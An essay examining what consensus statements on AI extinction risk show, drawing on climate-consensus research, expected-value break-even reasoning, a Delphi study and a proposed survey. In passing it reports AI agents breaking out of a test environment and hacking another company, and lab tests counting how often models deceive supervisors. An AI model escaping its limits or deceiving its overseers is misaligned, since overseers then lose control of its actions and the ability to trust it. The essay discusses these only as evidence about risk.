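The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 accepted a longer list of claims. They see "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also say that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools for a coordinated slowdown. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

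"Real" suggests more than a theoretical possibility, but it doesn't set a minimum probability. The signers say that society "may need the option to buy time", and leave open when to use that option, who would decide, and how long a slowdown would last. Someone who expects never to need the option can still sign as a precaution.

Some signers added personal comments, which go well beyond the text they all accepted. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Laura Weidinger of Google begins with a condition, "if it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity", and asks for assurances on governance, safety and the public interest. A reader couldn't tell from the signatures alone that Gao thinks survival is at stake.

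Neither statement implies the other. The employees didn't mention extinction, and the signers of the 2023 sentence didn't ask for any means of slowing AI down.

The *International AI Safety Report* is a different kind of joint text. Governments commissioned it at a 2023 summit in Britain, and Bengio led the 96 experts who wrote the first edition, published in early 2025. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) points out that the report's main purpose is to bring evidence together, including evidence of where experts already agree. Bommasani thinks there is no established process for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy.

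The first edition describes a range of expert opinion on loss of control, from those who find it implausible to those who think it likely. Sceptics and pessimists can both accept that description because it only reports what experts think, so an author can agree with it without taking a position on how likely loss of control is. The description is still useful to a minister who has heard from only one side.

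### What a list of names can show

We know that 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but not how many others read it and declined, so we can't calculate what share endorsed it. The same is true of the 2023 sentence, whose signers also include politicians, business leaders and at least one climate scientist.

A list of signatures can still refute the claim that no expert takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, and AI Impacts' survey also refuted it. One sincere expert is enough, however many people refused to sign. But the list can't refute the more moderate claim that few experts think extinction is likely.

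The organisers also had a purpose that doesn't depend on anyone doubting the experts. The Center for AI Safety wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts take the most severe risks seriously. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*.

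Suppose every researcher in a laboratory is worried about AI but thinks the others would find the worry silly. They may all keep quiet for years. If their names appear together on a public list, each learns that the others are worried and that the others now know about their own worry. This matters even more for companies in a race. Nobody wants to slow down alone, so each company's staff need some assurance that their rivals would consider slowing down too. A statement that named a probability would lose many of the signatures that provide this assurance. This is a strong argument for weak wording, and it holds even if the signers are badly wrong about AI.

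It is harder to say whether the agreement is evidence about AI itself. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, argues that we can infer knowledge from a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation of it. For that, the experts should mean the same things by their words, rely on several kinds of evidence, and come from varied backgrounds. Miller imagines a case in which scientists all agree that passive smoking doesn't raise the risk of lung cancer, but tobacco companies supported all the studies. We would have reason to doubt the conclusion, however good the studies looked.

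The signers of the 2023 sentence are a varied group, including university researchers and executives of rival companies. The executives' interests are hard to judge, since talk of extinction makes their products sound powerful but also invites regulation. The group as a whole does much worse on shared meaning, because the organisers chose words that people could accept for different reasons. This vagueness attracts a diverse group of signers but also makes their agreement weaker evidence.

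### How a joint text can hide disagreement

The philosopher John Beatty argues that experts often have reasons to hide their differences and publicly endorse a position as "jointly accepted". In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), he examined a group of scientists who had to decide the largest acceptable dose of radiation, a technically difficult question of great political importance. The members had to choose between reaching a consensus and accurately reporting how far they disagreed, and their concerns about credibility and authority influenced the choice.

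A recommended limit can easily hide disagreement. Suppose one geneticist thinks a certain dose would cause a hundred inherited illnesses and another thinks it would cause ten thousand. They may still recommend the same limit, the first out of caution and the second because a lower one would be impractical. If they publish only the limit, the public can't tell that their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

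Experts can also reach agreement by leaving out whatever they disagree about. *Minority Reports* (Dang, 2023) gives an example from the IPCC's 2007 assessment. The scientists couldn't agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea level rise, so they left that contribution out, and their projection turned out to be well below later observations. Omitting the contribution to reach agreement made the projection less accurate, because it amounted to assuming that the ice sheets would add nothing.

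*On Masks and Masking* argues that worries about public compliance during the COVID-19 pandemic led to an overemphasis on the risks to children, and so to school closures. Officials can't weigh those risks properly if they never hear that experts disagree.

These examples don't all count equally against the AI statements. A reader could easily take the 2007 projection for a complete estimate, whereas the 2023 sentence plainly contains no probability. Its signers hid nothing about their estimates, and many have stated them elsewhere. Masking becomes a danger when a government or newspaper treats the sentence as the experts' whole opinion.

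Dang recommends that groups without a consensus publish a minority report alongside the majority's, as judges on the US Supreme Court do. The US National Institutes of Health allowed this in a programme that produced more than 160 reports on disputed medical questions between 1977 and 2013, but the programme's panels used the option only three times. Perhaps panel members rarely disagreed, or preferred not to dissent in public. A drawback of publishing dissent is that, according to evidence Dang cites, even modest scientific dissent reduces public support for environmental policies.

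Beatty and Alfred Moore have proposed a less demanding kind of agreement, which Miller summarises. Dissenters would keep their views, and everyone would agree only that the group had deliberated properly and that the result could stand as the group's position. An honest report of such an agreement would identify who still disagreed and about what.

### Winning a weak claim and using a strong one

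Supporters of a *motte-and-bailey doctrine* want to hold an ambitious claim that is hard to defend. When critics press them, they retreat to a modest claim that is easy to defend, and when the critics leave, they return to the ambitious one. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel, who explains the term on the Oxford University blog Practical Ethics, named this kind of doctrine after medieval castles, which often had a stone tower on a mound, called the motte, and an enclosed area of pleasant land around it, called the bailey. People lived in the bailey and retreated to the dark, damp tower when attackers came.

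The crudest version of the trick is to argue directly from the weak statement (the "motte") to the strong one (the "bailey"), for example, "Hundreds of experts agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so we must stop building AI now." The conclusion may be right, but the signatures don't support it, because many signers run companies that build AI.

Press coverage of the 2023 sentence made a smaller jump of this kind on the day it appeared. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Fortune (2023) reported a warning that AI threatens humanity's survival "on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics". The signers had compared the risks as priorities, not by size. Someone who thinks nuclear war is far more likely than an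 AI catastrophe could have signed the sentence but would reject both versions.

Shackel argues that a motte-and-bailey doctrine is not itself a fallacy, because a doctrine is a set of claims and a fallacy is a bad argument. So if one researcher says only that AI could be dangerous and another says that it will almost certainly kill everyone, neither has argued badly. Shackel would still allow us to criticise people who adhere to a doctrine containing both claims if the cautious members shield the bold ones from criticism.

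That standard is too harsh for a loose group of people who signed one sentence. Moderates in a broad movement aren't responsible for everything its radicals say. It is fairer to criticise the people who cite support for the weak claim as support for the strong one. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by showing that few experts expect extinction and concluding that nobody needs to prepare for it.

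### How probable must a disaster be?

We can test what an agreed statement justifies by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the fraction of the risk that a precaution removes, and *c* the cost of the precaution. The precaution reduces the expected loss by *p* × *r* × *L*, so on expected value it pays if

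*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* ÷ (*r* × *L*).

The right-hand side of the second formula is the break-even probability. Suppose a failure of the town's old dam would cost $200 million, and the council is considering three precautions. The last column shows how many of the ten engineers gave a probability above break-even.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability | Engineers above it |
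|---|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent inspections | $50,000 | 10% | 0.25% | 8 |
| Repairs | $3 million | 50% | 3% | 6 |
| A new dam | $60 million | 95% | 31.6% | 1 |

Knowing that *p* is above zero doesn't justify any of these. If *p* were one in a billion, the inspections would reduce the expected loss by two cents. If a precaution costs anything and the loss is finite, some probabilities above zero are too small to make it worthwhile.

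An agreed lower bound is much more useful. If all ten engineers accepted that the chance of failure is at least 5 percent, the repairs would cost $3 million and reduce the expected loss by at least $5 million, so the council could order them without knowing whether the engineer who said 5 percent or the one who said 60 was closer to the truth. An agreed upper bound can also help, since the council could rule out the new dam if all the engineers put the chance below 30 percent.

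The lower bound on *p* isn't enough without some agreement about the other quantities. Suppose a government would pay $1 million to save a life, and counts only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. A $10 billion AI safety programme that removed 1 percent of the risk of extinction would break even at a probability of 0.0125 percent, or 1 in 8,000. If the programme removed only a thousandth of 1 percent of the risk, the break-even probability would be 12.5 percent. Two experts who both put extinction at 5 percent could therefore disagree about the programme because one doubts it would work. Some experts might even think that *r* is negative, meaning that the programme would increase the risk, for instance if a restriction let less careful developers take the lead.

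Those who signed the 2023 sentence have in effect judged that some precautions pass this test. One signatory may think extinction is fairly likely, and another may think it would be so terrible that a small probability is enough. A government can learn from their signatures that they think something is worth doing, but not which programme to fund or how much to spend. The employees' request in *Pacing the Frontier* is easier to evaluate because it is for a specific precaution. If developing the tools costs little compared with using them, that precaution has a low break-even probability, and people who would oppose an actual slowdown could reasonably support it.

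### Tiny probabilities of huge losses

If *L* is large enough, almost any precaution passes the test. Suppose that extinction would also prevent the lives of 10,000 trillion future people. At a probability of one in a trillion, a programme that removed 1 percent of the risk would still save 100 lives on average. If we imagine enough additional future people, the expected benefit exceeds any given cost, so knowing only that *p* is above zero would be enough to justify the programme.

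Many people take this as a sign that the reasoning is flawed. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an unimaginably large reward tomorrow. You are almost certain the stranger is lying, but if you give the promise any chance of being true, a large enough reward gives handing over the wallet a higher expected value than keeping it.

The same reasoning also supports the opposite policy. Slowing AI down presumably has some tiny chance of preventing the discovery of a cure for a disease that would otherwise wipe us out. Multiplied by the same enormous loss, that chance justifies speeding AI up. When both probabilities are tiny and nobody can say which is larger, we can't use the calculation to choose between the two policies.

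One could ignore all probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million, but a town that ignored ten thousand separate risks of that size would be ignoring a combined risk of about 1 percent. One could also cap how much any loss counts, but it is hard to defend a cap that makes the deaths of 80 billion people no worse than the deaths of 8 billion.

The objection is weaker against a probability of 1 percent, because the argument then doesn't need an astronomical number of future people. In the $10 billion programme example, the loss included only people alive now. Experts who want to justify precautions against AI would therefore gain a lot from agreeing on a modest lower bound, but very little from agreeing that extinction is possible.

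### Does counting agreement distract from the real dispute?

In *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus*, Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues (2017) object to the effort scientists have put into measuring agreement on "minimalist claims" such as "humans cause global warming". They argue that the important disputes are over other questions, such as how fast ice shelves will collapse and what governments should do. In their view, experts who keep repeating the 97 percent figure make a political question look like a scientific one and draw attention away from the values at stake.

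Pearce and colleagues also doubt that agreement among scientists drives policy. To explain why governments agreed in Montreal to limit ozone-destroying chemicals, they point to the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no one had predicted, and to a change of position by large chemical companies. Many other accounts credit a scientific consensus. Rick Perry didn't accept the consensus on climate change, but as governor of Texas he promoted wind power heavily and helped to make the state the leading American producer.

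John Cook, who led the best-known 97 percent study, defended it in Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming*. If people think that scientists disagree about the cause of warming, he said, they conclude that "we might as well wait until the scientists work it out". Opponents of climate policy had understood this, and the Republican strategist Frank Luntz had advised them to create an impression of scientific discord. Cook's team tested a weak proposition because the public doubted even that one. Skeptical Science describes a gap between scientists and the public on "the mere question of whether humans are causing global warming".

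A weak proposition is the right one to measure if it is the one people dispute, so measuring it becomes less useful as the public comes to accept it. In *A Reply to Cook and Oreskes on Climate Science Consensus Messaging* (2017), Pearce and colleagues cite American polls from that year in which 58 percent thought warming was mostly human-caused and 69 percent of registered voters wanted the country to take part in the Paris agreement. Only 13 percent knew that more than 90 percent of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. Most people who held these views had evidently reached them without knowing that figure.

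The polls don't show that the figure is useless, though. Someone who guesses that 80 percent of scientists agree is wrong about the number but still knows that most do. Support for the Paris agreement might also have been higher if more people had known the figure. Cook and Oreskes accept that climate policy requires more than public belief in a consensus. They disagree with Pearce and colleagues mostly about how much effort the message deserves.

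The psychologist Dan Kahan worries instead that the message sets people against each other. He told *Scientific American* that campaigners had turned the 97 percent figure into a "bumper sticker" for telling doubters they are stupid. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, worries that the public takes "consensus" to mean the result of an opinion poll. Hawks reports that Thorp cites the researcher Kathleen Hall Jamieson's observation that opponents can discredit a claim of consensus just by finding a few scientists who disagree.

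### A trial in 27 countries

Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tested how people respond to the weak claim and whether adding a danger claim has any further effect. They recruited 10,527 people in the summer of 2023, mostly through social media and mailing lists. They described the survey as being about popular news topics, so that people with strong views on climate wouldn't be especially likely to take part.

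Participants first guessed what percentage of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and what percentage agree that it is a crisis. The computer then randomly showed each of them one of three messages:

- "97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening."
- The same sentence, followed by the statement that 88 percent of climate scientists agree that climate change "constitutes a crisis".
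- A statement that 97 percent of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day. This was the control group.

After reading a paragraph about the film *Dune 2* as a distraction, participants guessed the percentages again and gave their own opinions. The table shows the differences between groups as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers.

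| Outcome | Human-cause message compared with control | Message with crisis line compared with control | Effect of adding the crisis line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess of how many scientists accept human-caused climate change | 0.47 | 0.47 | – |
| Guess of how many scientists see a crisis | – | 0.23 | – |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 0.07 | – |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.10 | 0.09 | – |
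| Belief that it is a crisis | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Worry | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.47 means that a random person who saw the message would give a higher answer than a random person in the control group about 63 percent of the time. With a *d* of 0.06, the figure is 52 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The messages clearly taught people what scientists think but hardly changed people's own views. The researchers also found weak evidence that neither message directly affected support for public action.

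Adding the danger claim made no useful difference to people's belief in a crisis, their worry or their support for action. Večkalov and colleagues suggest that there was little to correct, since participants had already guessed on average that 84 percent of scientists see a crisis, close to the actual 88 percent. Their average guess for human-caused climate change, 85 percent, was 12 points too low. The researchers also suggest that 88 percent may not be high enough to persuade anyone, because readers can see that about one scientist in eight doesn't agree.

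The 88 percent figure also has much weaker support than the message implied. It comes from *Nature*'s poll of 92 IPCC authors, so "88% of climate scientists" refers to about 80 people who chose to answer a journalist's questionnaire.

The trial gives some support to both sides of the argument over consensus messages. Contrary to Kahan's fear, the messages didn't backfire among people on the political right or those with little trust in climate scientists. These groups corrected their guesses about scientific agreement more than others did, mainly because they had started further from the right answer. Pearce and colleagues could reply that a better guess is of little use if it doesn't change anyone's support for action.

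But each participant read one short message once, in a survey that took about six minutes. More than two-thirds had a university degree, and the researchers measured support for action with a single question about whether society should do more or less. A small effect could also matter if millions of people see the message. Nobody saw the crisis line by itself, so the trial can't show whether a danger claim would work better or worse on its own than the human-cause claim.

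## Which statement about AI risk could command a consensus?

The messages in the 27-country trial could cite 97 percent agreement because nearly all climate scientists accept that humans are causing climate change. No survey has found that much support for a statement about AI risk. Whether any such statement could command a consensus depends partly on how much agreement we require.

### How much agreement is enough?

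Bommasani defines scientific consensus as general agreement among the experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence that has built up over time. This definition excludes agreement that comes from fashion or shared interests, but does not specify what share of experts must agree. In *How to identify a scientific fact* (Oxford University Press, 2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers argues that a claim is an established fact if more than 95 percent of a large, diverse and international scientific community agree on it as a result of scientific work. *What is future-proof science?* requires at least 95 percent to be willing to call the claim a "scientific fact", so leaning towards it is not enough. Vickers's examples include that the Sun is a star and that the continents drift, and he says that no claim meeting the standard has ever been overturned.

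That record is hard to check because nobody polled scientists in 1850. But it makes sense to require that the community be international. From the 1930s to the 1950s, scientists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss continental drift, while those in South Africa were more open to it. A poll of American scientists alone might have found a mistaken consensus.

Vickers then helped to build a method for measuring agreement on a large scale. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which researchers at 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed 20,085 scientists, nearly always at their own institution. The survey took about ten seconds to complete and asked how far the scientists agreed, on a five-point scale, that science has put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19.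 About a third replied, a high rate for this kind of survey, and 93.2 percent of them agreed.

Even the viral cause of COVID-19 therefore fell short of 95 percent. Physicists agreed as often as everyone else, so ignorance doesn't explain the result. Some scientists may think nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt, and one objected that the virus only triggers the disease, while lifestyle and other illnesses also help to cause it. At Argentina's national research council, only 78 percent agreed. When the researchers asked there again, using the wording "scientific evidence shows us" that a virus causes COVID-19, 142 of 143 agreed. Vickers had already learned how much wording matters from a trial question about the colour of grass, which started so much philosophical argument that the answers were nearly worthless, according to Coda Story.

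Vickers and colleagues conclude that comparing a result with a baseline from the same method is better than requiring a fixed score. If this kind of poll finds 93 percent agreement on the cause of COVID-19, a claim about AI shouldn't need a higher percentage. They also show that the same replies can produce four different scores, depending on whether one drops the neutral answers and whether "strongly agree" counts double.

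Their results suggest that surveys with fewer replies may overstate agreement. Among the first 4,505 people to answer, 95.2 percent agreed, which means that only about 89 percent of the remaining 2,302 did. If people who reply late are more likely to disagree, those who never reply may be even more likely to. Most surveys of AI researchers have had response rates between 5 and 15 percent.

A reasonable bar for consensus on a claim about AI risk is that nine in ten respondents accept it, counting those who take no position in the total. In the verdicts below, "likely" means that a well-run poll of people who publish AI research would probably reach that bar today. "Possible" means that it might do so with careful wording or somewhat more evidence, and "unlikely" means that many researchers would have to change their minds. A few famous dissenters wouldn't disprove a consensus of this size,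 because even if 93 percent of 100,000 researchers accepted a claim, 7,000 would not.

### What 272 experts agreed on

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously in several rounds. Between rounds they see the others' answers and reasons, and they can revise their own answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. The study ran in late 2025 and covered 24 risks from AI, including fraud, job losses and weapons.

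The experts used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable different groups are to each risk, and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90 percent of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 percent were equal to it. For a median of 4, at least 90 percent of the experts had to answer 3, 4 or 5, and more than 60 percent had to answer 4.

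Agreement was most common at the ends of the scale. When the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81 percent of the combinations of group and risk met the rule for consensus, compared with 14 percent when it was "moderately vulnerable". The experts agreed, for example, that people who use AI are extremely vulnerable to a concentration of power. For most risks, they also agreed that developers of general-purpose AI are highly responsible.

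Some of this pattern may come from the rule itself. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half of the experts must have answered 5, so the rule requires only slightly more than another 10 percent to give that answer. A median of 3 can occur when hardly anyone answers 3. The 90 percent condition has the opposite effect, because it allows only two answers around a median of 5 but three around a median of 3. The published percentages don't show how far these effects cancel out.

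The experts agreed about who would suffer and who should act, but this does not mean they agreed that the harm is likely. Two experts can both say that the public is extremely vulnerable to AI-designed viruses even if one thinks such a virus is almost inevitable and the other thinks it is very unlikely.

To estimate probabilities, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues applied no consensus rule to these answers. They explain that the usual rules suit single ratings, not distributions, and that making experts choose one level would have hidden their uncertainty. This is a good reason to collect distributions, but the researchers could still have measured agreement on them by reporting an exceedance share, such as the share of experts who gave a catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance.

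They reported averages instead. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe within five years, assuming no new precautions, was at least 10 percent. This doesn't show that most of the experts would accept "at least 10 percent" for each of those risks, because a few very high answers can pull an average well above what most people think, as with the estimates for the dam. According to the paper, the experts "diverge sharply" on how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes.

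"Catastrophic" also covered very different events, including more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and severe damage to democracy or privacy. The panelists work on AI risk, and some had put themselves forward, so their average is probably higher than that of AI researchers in general.

### The candidates

The table gives the closest result from any survey of AI researchers, though some of the matches are loose.

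| Statement | Nearest measured share | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents have already acted outside the limits set for them | None | Likely |
| Advanced AI could be dangerous | 86% are seriously concerned about AI spreading false information | Likely |
| Catastrophic risk from AI deserves more research | 70% want more priority for AI safety research | Possible |
| A catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war is plausible this century | 36% | Possible |
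| Loss of control is the main route to catastrophe | 4% name alignment and control as their main worry | Unlikely |
| The chance of an extinction-level outcome is at least 1 percent | At least 58% | Possible |
| It is at least 5 percent | 58% | Unlikely |
| It is at least 10 percent | 38 to 51%, depending on the question | Unlikely |
| It lies in a narrow range, such as 5 to 10 percent | About 20% | Unlikely |
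| AI development should slow | More than half favour slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems | Unlikely |

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A statement that such events have happened requires no forecast and no judgment about how much risk is acceptable, so even someone who thinks talk of extinction is hype can accept it. The wording should leave out motives, because "the agents tried to escape" would start an argument about whether software can try to do anything.

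**Advanced AI could be dangerous.** The share who agree is probably above 86 percent, since anyone seriously concerned about AI-generated falsehoods presumably thinks AI can do harm. But this is a very weak claim, since it is just as true of cars and electricity.

The survey asked about giving safety research more priority. Researchers who compete for the same grants have a reason to say no, even if they take the danger seriously. A statement that doesn't rank safety research against other work, such as "governments should fund research on whether AI could cause a catastrophe", would probably win more agreement. It might also attract sceptics who want evidence before they accept any estimate of the risk.

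**A catastrophe like nuclear war.** The 36 percent looks low beside the 2023 median of 5 percent for an extinction-level outcome within 100 years. Most people would consider such an outcome at least as bad as a nuclear war. Opinion may have changed between the two surveys, or many researchers may not call a 5 percent chance "plausible". Replacing that word with a number would help. A catastrophe on this scale includes extinction and many lesser disasters, so more researchers should agree that it has "at least a 1 percent chance" than would agree for extinction alone.

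**Loss of control as the main route.** This dominant-cause claim would not command a consensus because researchers fear too many other causes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes "doom" as a catch-all that includes people using AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. The Delphi experts each chose the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years, and only 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. The causes also overlap. If a terrorist makes a virus with the help of an AI system that was supposed to refuse, one researcher may blame misuse and another a failure of control.

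A consensus that AI has at least a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human power can't be ruled out, because nobody has reported how many researchers answered 1 percent or more. Agreement would be harder to reach on extinction alone. For nine in ten respondents to put the chance at 5 percent or more, about a third of all respondents would have to raise their estimates. Vickers's stricter standard excludes the statements at 1, 5 and 10 percent for now, because few researchers would call any probability of extinction a scientific fact.

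A narrow range could not command a consensus, because only about one researcher in five gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5 but less than 10 percent. A range wide enough to include nearly everyone's estimate, like the old range for climate sensitivity, would run from 0 to about 70 percent, and a minister given that range would not know what to do.

**Slowing down.** The majority that Sandle reported may be far short of nine in ten. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in general terms for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed. According to The Jerusalem Post, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies' version of slowing down amounts to "don't speed up a lot". Irving and the executives could all endorse a vague statement about slowing down and still disagree about what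 it means. A statement that specified how much to slow down, and what should happen if a rival refuses, would lose many supporters.

### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

Most of the statements unlikely to command a consensus are about what will happen or what would cause it. Evidence from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) suggests that the disagreement over extinction lies mainly in such claims. The study used three language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, had said about AI between 2018 and early 2026. The models broke each argument into premises, sorted these by type, and then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. In 82 percent of the pairs from different speakers, the two conclusions were incompatible.

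For each of these pairs, the models looked for the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast (what will be true) | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual (what is true now) | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative (what is desirable) | 11.1% | 16.6% |

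The small remainder concerns definitions. Forecasts cause far more disagreement than their number would suggest, while facts about the present cause much less.

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are close to opposite extremes on the chance of catastrophe, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and Yampolskiy doesn't. LeCun also thinks that many well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one, while Yampolskiy replies that there would be no second chance after an existential disaster. Finally, LeCun points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, but Yampolskiy doubts that this tells us anything about a failure that would kill everyone.

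If this is typical, there is more hope of a consensus, because evidence can in principle change beliefs about causes and forecasts, while arguments about values are harder to settle. When the models analysed the same podcast's discussions of AI companions, more of the disagreement was about what makes a relationship valuable.

But podcast guests are not a sample of AI researchers, and people often leave their values unstated. The models had to infer 42.5 percent of the evaluative premises. A guest who would accept some risk of extinction for a good chance of curing ageing may prefer not to say so in public, and a model might not infer it. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover how the models classified the disagreements. Koçak and colleagues find some support in an earlier project that brought opposing experts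 together for months and also traced their differences mainly to forecasts and causal beliefs.

### A temperature record and a forecast

Climate scientists once disagreed about causes too. They could settle much of it because they had a measured trend to explain and testable physics. If a brighter sun had caused the warming, for example, the upper atmosphere should have warmed along with the surface, but it cooled. The Pew Research Center now says "almost all" climate scientists attribute the warming mostly to human activity, according to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change*.

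AI researchers can't run a comparable test of the claim that a system more capable than people would escape human control, because no such system has existed. In the Delphi study, experts disagreed more about risks with no historical rates to consult, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, than about risks such as cybercrime, where past losses gave them some guide. Climate scientists likewise agree much less about future warming than about the cause of past warming.

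The lack of consensus is not evidence that the risk is small. In 1990 the IPCC could not yet distinguish human-caused warming from natural variability, although people had been adding greenhouse gases to the air for well over a century.

One could reply that the risk from AI is no longer pure speculation. Agents have broken out of test environments, and laboratories can give a model staged chances to deceive its supervisors and count how often it does. These results bear directly on the causal dispute, because several of the optimists on the podcast argued that AI lacks any drive to do harm since people design it. That argument is harder to make if systems keep doing things their designers tried to prevent.

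This reply is convincing for the claim that control can fail, but much less convincing for the claim about extinction. LeCun could cite the July incident as a failure that people noticed and survived. Yampolskiy could answer that people will notice and survive every failure except the last. A single incident is consistent with both views. Researchers would learn more from a long record of how often agents exceed their limits, how long people take to notice and how much damage follows. They could then see whether the failures become harder to contain as the systems improve.

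Some people at the leading AI laboratories already find the evidence alarming. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, backed him. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, and his personal estimate of the chance was "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). His colleague Samuel Marks, also speaking for himself, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, but gave no figure. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more in an AI safety group's campaign video. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers,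 2026).

These are individual views, and they don't all concern the same proposition. Hubinger's estimate has a ten-year deadline, while Nanda's, as reported, has none, so anyone who accepts Hubinger's must accept Nanda's, but not the reverse. Christiano was talking about loss of control, which people might survive. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low, so his figure depends on a forecast about later systems. Axios notes that inside a laboratory, "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

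Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If true, this is important because senior staff probably know the most about unreleased systems. An anonymous survey of laboratory staff could test the claim, but statements from a handful of people who chose to speak out can't.

### A questionnaire that would measure it

Existing surveys ask different people about different statements, so we can't tell how many researchers accept one statement and reject another. A better survey would ask the same respondents about all of the following items, each of which makes only one claim.

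| | Item | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large language models sometimes present false statements as facts. | Accept or reject |
| 2 | Since January 2026, at least one AI agent has entered a computer system that its developer had not allowed it to enter. | Accept or reject |
| 3 | How likely is it that, before 2100, AI will be a necessary cause of an event that kills more than 1 million people within five years? | Probability |
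| 4 | How likely is such an event with more than 800 million deaths? | Probability |
| 5 | How likely is such an event with no human survivors? | Probability |
| 6 | How likely is it that, in 2100, people will be alive but unable to shut down the AI systems that run most of the world economy? | Probability |
| 7 | If the event in item 4 happens, how likely is it that the main cause will be AI systems acting against the instructions of the people in charge of them? | Probability |
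| 8 | What is the highest probability of the event in item 4 that the world should accept in return for the benefits of AI? | Probability |
| 9 | Governments should spend more than they do now on research into the risk of the event in item 4. | Accept or reject |
| 10 | The United States and China should jointly ban the training of AI systems more capable than today's for at least one year. | Accept or reject |

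Every item would also offer "no position", and the researchers would publish each share with and without the people who chose it.

Item 1 is a baseline. If only 94 percent accept a statement that hardly anyone in the field disputes, then 92 percent for item 2 is about as high as such a survey can produce. Items 3 to 5 describe nested events, so the researchers could count how many people inconsistently give a deadlier event a higher probability. The items use fixed numbers of deaths instead of words like "catastrophic", and item 6 treats loss of power separately from extinction.

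All respondents would first see the same examples of common and rare events. A random half would then give their probabilities as percentages, and the other half as "1 in X". The form would show each answer in both formats ("2 percent, or 1 in 50") and let the respondent change it. Comparing the two halves' original answers would show how much the format matters. If the two medians still differed by a factor of a thousand after respondents had made their changes, nobody should rely on either.

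The most useful result would be the highest probability that at least 90 percent of respondents give or exceed in their answers to item 4. If 90 percent answer 0.5 percent or more, there is a consensus that the risk is at least 0.5 percent, and a government can compare that lower bound with the break-even probability of a precaution. Item 8 helps to separate disagreements about values from disagreements about forecasts. If two researchers both answer 3 percent to item 4, but one would accept a 5 percent risk and the other only 0.01 percent, they disagree about values.

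The survey's main weakness is its length. Vickers and colleagues got replies from a third of the scientists they invited, partly because their survey took only ten seconds, whereas answering ten questions carefully might take ten minutes. The researchers could send item 4 alone to a separate random sample, with each invitation coming from a colleague at the recipient's institution. If that larger group's answers resembled those of the people who completed the whole questionnaire, the questionnaire's length probably did not deter a particular kind of researcher.
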